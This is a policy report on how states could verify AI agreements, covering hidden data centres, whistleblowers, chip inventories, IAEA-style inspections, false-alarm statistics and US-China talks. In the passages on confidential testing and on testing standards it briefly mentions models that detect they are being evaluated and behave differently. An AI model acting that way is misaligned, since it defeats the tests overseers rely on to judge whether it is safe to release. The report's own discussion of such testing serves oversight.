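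Screening can also produce many false leads. Suppose a verifier screens 5,000 large buildings, one of which is a hidden data centre. A method that recognises data centres 90% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of other buildings would produce about 100 false leads. If the verifier then checked the flagged buildings with a second, independent method, such as reviewing customs records, and it had the same error rates, only about two false leads would remain. However, the chance that the hidden site was still on the list would fall from 90% to 81%.

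Spreading training over many small sites makes it harder to detect, because each site is less conspicuous. Scher and co-authors therefore proposed in 2025 that owners register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) proposes also requiring registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Satellites can't find clusters this small, so enforcement would depend mainly on chip records and people.

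### Intelligence agencies and staff interviews

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, break into computers and recruit informants without the suspected state's consent. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. In an agreement between the United States and China, for example, a third country might trust each to watch the other, since each would have an interest in exposing the other's violations.

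Outsiders can rarely check evidence from intelligence agencies. An agency may lose its source if it publishes an intercepted message, but other countries have to take its word if it doesn't. Intelligence may therefore be most useful for deciding where to look. An inspection or satellite image can then provide evidence that other countries can examine.

In interviews, a verifier asks staff about their work and looks for contradictions. An engineer might mention a project that isn't in the declaration, or a purchasing manager might remember an order for more cooling equipment than the declared sites could use. To protect secrets, both sides would agree on the permitted topics beforehand. Baker and colleagues point out that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but do not recommend developing them, since governments could abuse them.

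### Protecting whistleblowers

People who could blow the whistle on a hidden data centre include construction workers, electricians, security guards, suppliers and accountants, as well as AI researchers. Some may not realise that they know about a violation, so a verifier could let employees compare the relevant part of a declaration with what they have seen at work.

Whistleblowers first need a safe way to contact the verifier. Encrypted messages are little use to someone whose computer is compromised or who works in front of a camera. Baker and colleagues propose an office near the workplace that the verifier secures. The company or state would regularly send relevant employees there for private meetings of equal length, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower from the visit. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each, so the verifier would have to focus on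 those most likely to know something. The company or state might send impostors or leave people out, but anyone who took part in that deception could report it too.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors and suppliers' staff who report breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act. They can report directly to a public authority. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower has to prove that the report was not the reason. However, the directive doesn't override national rules on classified information, which would probably cover a secret government data centre.

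The United States has narrower whistleblower rules for particular industries and states. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably not protect an electrician who wired a secret data hall. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman reports has passed the Senate, would create anonymous channels and financial rewards for people who report illegal chip exports.

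Baker and colleagues model their proposed rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2018, three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. Their reward was a fifth of the bank's $415 million settlement from 2016. Rewards can attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when a verifier can confirm the claim independently. A treaty violation might not lead to any fine, so the parties would need a separate fund to pay whistleblowers.

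Laws against dismissal offer little protection when the whistleblower's own government ordered the concealment. Telling a foreign inspector about a secret military site may count as espionage. An agreement would need to require each state to legalise reporting to the verifier, and other members could offer asylum, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The offer would be of little use to many people unless it also covered their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that leaders publicly declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. This could help someone who wants to refuse, but a leader who secretly approved the project might make the same declaration.

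Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups, but low against states. Chip registries with location checks are rated high against non-state groups and medium against states. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but a state probably has more power than a company to keep its staff silent.

### When 200 people know the secret

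Suppose 200 people know about a hidden data centre and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With 400 people, it rises to 98%. This figure may overstate how hard it is to keep a large project secret, because it assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak. A government can choose staff for their loyalty, watch them all and threaten them with the same punishment, so if one person stays silent, the others probably will too.

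Suppose there is a 50% chance that the selection worked and nobody will ever report, and a 50% chance that it failed and each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1% per person, but the probability of at least one report is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) ≈ 49%.

Doubling the staff to 400 raises this only to about 50%, because more people don't help if the selection worked. Careful selection may also lower the average person's chance of reporting. If that were 0.05% a year, 200 people would produce a report in about 10% of years, even if they decided independently.

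The Soviet biological weapons programme was large and stayed secret for years, which is a reason to take the lower figures seriously. A verifier can improve its chances by reaching people the government did not select for loyalty, such as builders, equipment suppliers and former employees. Their reasons for speaking or staying silent are less likely to match those of the core staff.

AI may reduce the number of people involved. If automation cut the staff from 200 to 20, the first calculation would give only an 18% chance of a report each year. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though a state could leave out that training. Even if AI takes over all the engineering, they expect some people to remain, including the project's leaders and the staff who build and maintain the data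 centre.

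## Putting the checks into an agreement between states

Checks can turn up evidence of a possible violation, such as a hidden data centre or a gap in a log, but an agreement between states also has to settle who collects that evidence, who judges it and what happens next.

Suppose two states agreed to a modest rule that no frontier model may be widely deployed until it has undergone agreed tests. They might define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or built from such a model, and wide deployment as access for more than 10,000 people besides the developer's own staff and testers. Soldiers and civil servants would have to count toward the 10,000, or a government could give its whole army an untested model.

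### One rule from declaration to finding

Suppose a developer in country A plans such a model and country B is the verifier. Before training starts, the developer notifies its own regulator, which sends B a declaration of the planned compute, clusters and dates. The United Nations scientific advisers describe a version in which the company renting out the chips would check for this notice before giving the developer access. Two companies would then have to lie to hide a run, but the check wouldn't cover developers that own their chips. The weak point is that none of the national laws described earlier requires anyone to send a declaration to a rival government.

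Inspectors from B, accompanied by A's officials, then count the chips at the declared clusters. If the developer declares 9×10²⁵ FLOP for a run that took 3×10²⁶, it has to account for another 146 million chip-hours, about two months' work for 100,000 chips. Counting chips needs no new technology, but both governments would have to admit a rival's inspectors to their AI data centres.

The developer keeps the training record. A trusted cluster reruns a sample of it and gives B a hash of the finished weights, which ties the later steps to this model. These methods are unproven at scale, because researchers have tested them on small models and mostly left out reinforcement learning.

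Officials from both states run the confidential test together. B supplies secret questions, and the cluster reports only whether the model passed. Nobody has built a cluster that both governments trust. According to the UN advisers, expert estimates for hardware that could support verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The two sides would also have to agree on a pass mark, and the model might detect that it is being tested.

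After release, A's regulator makes the developer commit to its logs, while B draws samples and sends questions from ordinary accounts. This works reasonably well for a public service but badly for a model that only A's army uses, because B has no account.

B's intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centres. This search matters less for this rule than for most, since a developer can't serve millions of customers in secret. A model trained at a hidden site would break the rule only once many people were using it, and B could then ask for its test result. However, A might release the model's weights through an unknown foreign company and deny any connection.

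A joint commission, which does not yet exist, would issue a finding of "compliant", "non-compliant" or "unresolved". With equal numbers of members from each state, either state could block a finding against itself.

The confidential test is the weakest part today. Inspectors could start counting chips soon after receiving permission, but the two states would still lack a cluster they both trust and a test that settles whether a model is dangerous. The rule does help the verifier by requiring the developer to show a passing result before release, so B doesn't have to prove that a test never took place.

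### Who would do the checking

The two states could check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Each would have a strong motive to look closely, and could withdraw the other's access if its own were withdrawn. *Who watches the watchers*, a comparison of arms control agreements, found that inspection and heavy obligations were concentrated in two-party agreements. Agreements with more members gave those members more room to consult each other but weaker powers to inspect. Under a two-party arrangement, every other country would still have to rely on assurances from the two strongest.

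Alternatively, national regulators could inspect companies in their own countries while an international body certifies the regulators. Civil aviation works roughly like this: the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national authorities, which inspect airlines. Company secrets would stay within the country. But the arrangement fails if the government itself is hiding a project, because the regulator works for that government.

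At present there would be little to certify. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where different officials hold the power and the expertise in model testing. In the United States, CAISI has the most testing experience, but it can't stop a release and its agreements with developers are voluntary. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks.

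The same month's executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, mainly to test for cyber risks. China has a stronger legal basis because its regulators already require companies to register and test models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. Yet according to Asia Society, China also has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

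An inspectorate like the IAEA would employ its own staff and answer to many governments. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could question employees and examine hardware would make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. That is plausible at sites that admit inspectors. Lawfare examines how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) handled difficult cases, including Iran and Syria, and finds limits that an AI inspectorate would probably share.

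One limit is that states can be slow to act on a violation. An Iranian opposition group exposed the undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the IAEA's board, whose members are governments, did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005 or report it to the UN Security Council until February 2006. Most generations of AI models don't last the three and a half years this took.

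Mutual inspection looks more realistic than a new agency for the United States and China, because they own most of what needs checking and neither would readily let other states decide its case by vote. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one to two years, with technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight, and narrow confidence-building measures on risks such as cyberattacks.

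### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

Whichever body does the checking can borrow working methods from the IAEA. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviewed 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for an AI equivalent of each. It considered how technically complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need several countries, who would want it, and whether it could be ready within about a year.

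She rates a database of open-source information as the most feasible of the three tools she discusses in detail. The IAEA's version collects news, government publications, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day. Software tags each item by country, facility and likely relevance, and analysts correct the tags. A version for AI could cover model releases, patents and hardware shipments. Independent researchers could build it without any government's consent, but it would contain only public information.

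Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States sometimes give the IAEA more than they have to, such as extra trade data, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers could similarly publish incident reports and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. Krawec notes that this depends on developers' willingness, which may be lowest when the information is embarrassing.

She gives a low rating to hardware inventories, which are modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that facilities send to the IAEA. The obstacle is institutional. Chip counting can be far from use even when it is technically ready, because only a body with the power to demand such lists could make them complete.

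The IAEA's most useful practice may be comparing what a state declares with what inspectors find and with information from other sources. If a company declares 50,000 chips and inspectors count 50,000, but customs records suggest 80,000, the agency knows to investigate the difference even though the declaration and the inspection agree.

Tools that measure nuclear material don't transfer well to AI. Inspectors can find particles from enrichment on a wall years later, but a developer can erase nearly every trace of a training run. The IAEA also has a fixed threshold for how much material matters. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb, and the agency aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within a month. AI has no agreed equivalent, and a threshold set in FLOP would have to be lowered as algorithms improved.

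Krawec also suggests an international research initiative on verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. Using the partnership would be quicker than founding a new agency, but she wants the initiative to include China and the United States in particular, and China is not an OECD member.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 sites, of which 2% are cheating. Their method detects 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. It will flag 18 of the 20 cheaters and 49 of the 980 honest sites, so the chance that a flagged site is really cheating is

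18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

An accurate method can therefore produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. It is much better at clearing sites, since only 2 of the 933 sites it doesn't flag (about 0.2%) are cheating.

The result depends on how likely the observer thought cheating was before the inspection. If B believed there was a 20% chance that a site was cheating, the same alarm raises its estimate to 82%. An observer who started at 1% ends at 15%. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from identical evidence and still disagree about whether to impose sanctions.

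Alarms will also be routine. An honest country with 50 declared sites has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in each round of inspections. If states treated every alarm as an accusation, the agreement could collapse even if no one had cheated.

### From a question to a sanction

After an alarm, B should first ask A for clarification. A might have ten days to explain, for instance by producing repair records for chips that seemed to be missing. B could then apply a second, independent method, as in the earlier search for hidden sites. With the same error rates, an alarm from both methods would be right about 87% of the time, but requiring both would let more cheaters go undetected.

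If doubts remain, B could demand a challenge inspection, as states can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors under that treaty give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive, and the inspected state has up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them inside the perimeter. The state can protect secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter, provided it offers another way to resolve the concern. A three-quarters majority of the treaty's executive council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive. But no member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. If requesting an inspection seems too hostile, the right to do so may deter little, so an AI agreement might give each side a small annual quota to make requests seem less hostile.

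The penalty should depend on how serious the breach is and how strong the evidence is. A late log could lead to a correction and more frequent sampling. If A refused an inspection, the commission could suspend the model's approval. A confirmed secret training run might release B from its own obligations. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a milder sequence for companies. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work. Other developers are told and pause related work. All of them resume only after analysing the problem and taking precautions. Governments could use the same sequence when a discovery is dangerous but nobody has broken a rule.

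All this takes time, and B may have less of it each year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. It argues that such an agreement holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a cheater needs less time to pass the frozen frontier, even though everyone else is complying.

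Suppose B needs 30 days to detect a secret run, and clarification takes another 10, a challenge inspection 5 and a decision 15, for a total of 60 days. If the run would take a year at first and the compute a cheater can use doubles annually, the same run would take 183 days after one year, 91 after two and 46 after three. At that point, the model would be finished two weeks before the commission reached its finding. The parties would have to limit the growth of compute as well, or shorten the procedure and accept more mistakes.

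*AI breakout time*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that each new model speeds up work on its successor, so the last stretch towards dangerous capabilities goes fastest. Starting a pause at a higher capability level would therefore leave less warning. Nobody has measured this acceleration well enough to estimate the warning time in days.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are far from having any of this. Their first official AI dialogue took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel did not outlast the change of US administration, mainly because it relied on diplomats who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models.

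Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 and made it official at their September summit in Washington. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

Direct lines between the US and China have a poor record. In 1999, after US planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the AI channel requires shared vulnerabilities, not trust, but he also wanted named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures. IAPS's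 *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* adds consultation and review after each incident, which could reveal whether a warning arrived late or left something out.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

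Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The leaders did reaffirm, in a written joint declaration with Vladimir Putin, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports.

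The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention military decisions. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

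Anyone can check whether the dialogue meets, provided the governments announce its meetings. Only the two governments would know whether the incident channel works, though they could publish the results of regular test calls. Each side can evaluate the testing methods it receives by trying them on its own models, but it can't tell whether the other side uses them or is withholding better ones.

The Shenzhen understanding is the hardest to verify. Neither side has defined a "major" action, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither has explained how the understanding will work. Even with a definition, an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would still technically be involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.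 The understanding may still influence how each military writes its own rules, but neither side can base its defence plans on it.

### Why both governments resist limits

Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad.

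China objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A limit on new models would preserve the gap between American and Chinese models at the time it starts, and a limit tied to current chip stocks would preserve the larger gap in chips. The gap between models may now be small. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmarks in early October, compared with 15% earlier in the year. A small gap could make a pause more acceptable in Beijing and less acceptable in Washington. American agencies accuse Chinese firms of narrowing the gap by distilling US models, and China calls the accusation groundless.

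James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at a Brookings Institution event whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage. He replied, "The short answer is no," citing different perceptions of the risk and a lack of the data that negotiators would need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, cited in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), is a precedent for starting with shared measurements. American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites, and two years later a treaty limiting the size of underground tests took effect with new verification rules. In an AI version, each country could try to detect a false training record that the other had planted at an agreed site. However,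 relations were rapidly improving in 1988, so the experiment doesn't show that joint experiments can create trust by themselves.

### Three proposals and what each must check

The current proposals ask for very different amounts of verification.

| Proposal | What the verifier must check | What it can mostly ignore | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing standards | Which model took the tests, when, and whether it is the one in use | Research that leads to no release | Agreeing on tests that measure danger |
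| MIRI's draft treaty | Where nearly all AI chips are and what they do, plus training code, data and research | Ordinary software and small numbers of chips | Research that needs few chips |
| The "hardwired pause" | Chip factories and designs, a census of existing chips, and their use until owners retire them | Most uses of approved models on new chips | Finding the old chips |

Testing standards are the closest to what the two governments have discussed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued at the Brookings event that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits. These exchanges could cover, for example, how to test models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. His colleagues at Carnegie add that either country might make the next breakthrough in testing, so both would gain from sharing. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with "selective sharing"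 of limited information about incidents.

Critics doubt that this would slow the competition. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects little change because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. Many American policymakers worry instead that it would slow companies down, and Asia Society reports concern that even voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system. Standards also don't cover internal use of AI unless the parties extend the rule to it.

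The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers superintelligence a threat to human survival and wants to halt its development. Under the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research, while preserving today's safe applications.

The research ban makes this much harder to verify than a cap on compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes inspectors who review the code of permitted training runs for new methods, and classifiers that scan prompts, tool use and answers for forbidden research. Because inference needs relatively few chips, the scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. It would then read a large share of what people ask AI models, and many governments would want that ability for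 other reasons. Amodei, as noted earlier, rejects a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

More than two dozen researchers proposed the hardwired pause in early October 2026. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips would either lack some of the operations training needs or have one approved model's weights built into their circuits. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that they envision a pause of about ten years, with both the United States and China taking part. Owners would register their old chips, accept checks that the chips were not being used for training, and eventually retire them. In an article for Mint, Fithian, Holliday and a co-author suggest keeping some training-capable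 chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

Fithian's main argument is that a training run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra's would be hard to disguise as other work. He estimates that Astra's training took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. He adds that chips leave a long paper trail, since businesses report them to the tax authorities. This second argument is persuasive for companies but weaker for a government running a secret project, because the government controls its own tax authority.

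The old chips are the larger problem. Earlier tracing work suggested that about a million frontier chips could remain untraced. If one state held them all, it could do ten runs of Astra's size at once. More efficient training would also reduce the number of chips a cheater needs. At the low end of the estimates cited earlier, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 400 after five years. A pause would probably slow this research, but even a factor of 1.5 a year would bring the number down to about 1,700 after ten years.

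Mint acknowledges some of this. It says that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training efficiency improves, and that states might abandon it without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. It also questions whether politicians would have the patience. The optimism about the first few years seems better founded than the ten-year figure. As noted earlier, the new chips could still supply reinforcement learning on hidden hardware.

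### States outside the deal

A developer could move to a country that hasn't joined the agreement. The UN advisers warn that companies might avoid chip-based checks by renting data centres in other jurisdictions. The members' best response is to use their control over the supply of chips and of the Dutch machines and German mirrors needed to make them. A country that can't buy or make chips can't do much frontier training. Fithian thinks such controls could slow a superpower that refused to join, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than agreeing on a pause with it.

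Denial alone gives other states little reason to accept inspectors. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues drew lessons from existing security agreements. They note that the IAEA supports its members' peaceful use of nuclear energy and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, and they suggest sharing safe AI applications in the same way. Access to inference-only chips would be an obvious reward under a hardwired pause. However, after returning from Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow US companies to build data centres abroad. That would keep chips out of other countries' hands but also remove something Washington could offer them.

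### Who controls the inspectors

Inspectors can target some countries more than others. *Who watches the watchers* asks whether a regime's authority rests on consent, and whether a state can refuse or leave without losing everything. If the United States and China controlled the inspectorate, it might examine data centres in India and Brazil every month but American and Chinese ones only once a year. Publishing the number of inspections per country, adjusted for chip stocks, would at least make such a bias visible.

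Spying is another risk, as the CIA's infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq showed. States can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and an AI agreement could copy this right while penalising a state that used it to exclude nearly everyone. Separating the people who choose where to inspect from those who handle the confidential results would also help, so that one office couldn't use inspections to collect secrets.

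Companies could gain too much power as well. According to the hardwired pause proposal, existing frontier developers might become privileged monopolists, because nobody could train a model to compete with theirs. Regulators would then have to control prices and access until the pause ended.

A right to withdraw protects states from an inspectorate that abuses its powers, but it also helps cheaters. A member can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. How much a departing state could do immediately depends on the agreement. Under testing standards, it could release an untested model the next day. After several years of a hardwired pause, most of its declared chips would be unable to train such a model, so it would first have to rebuild its supply of chips that could.
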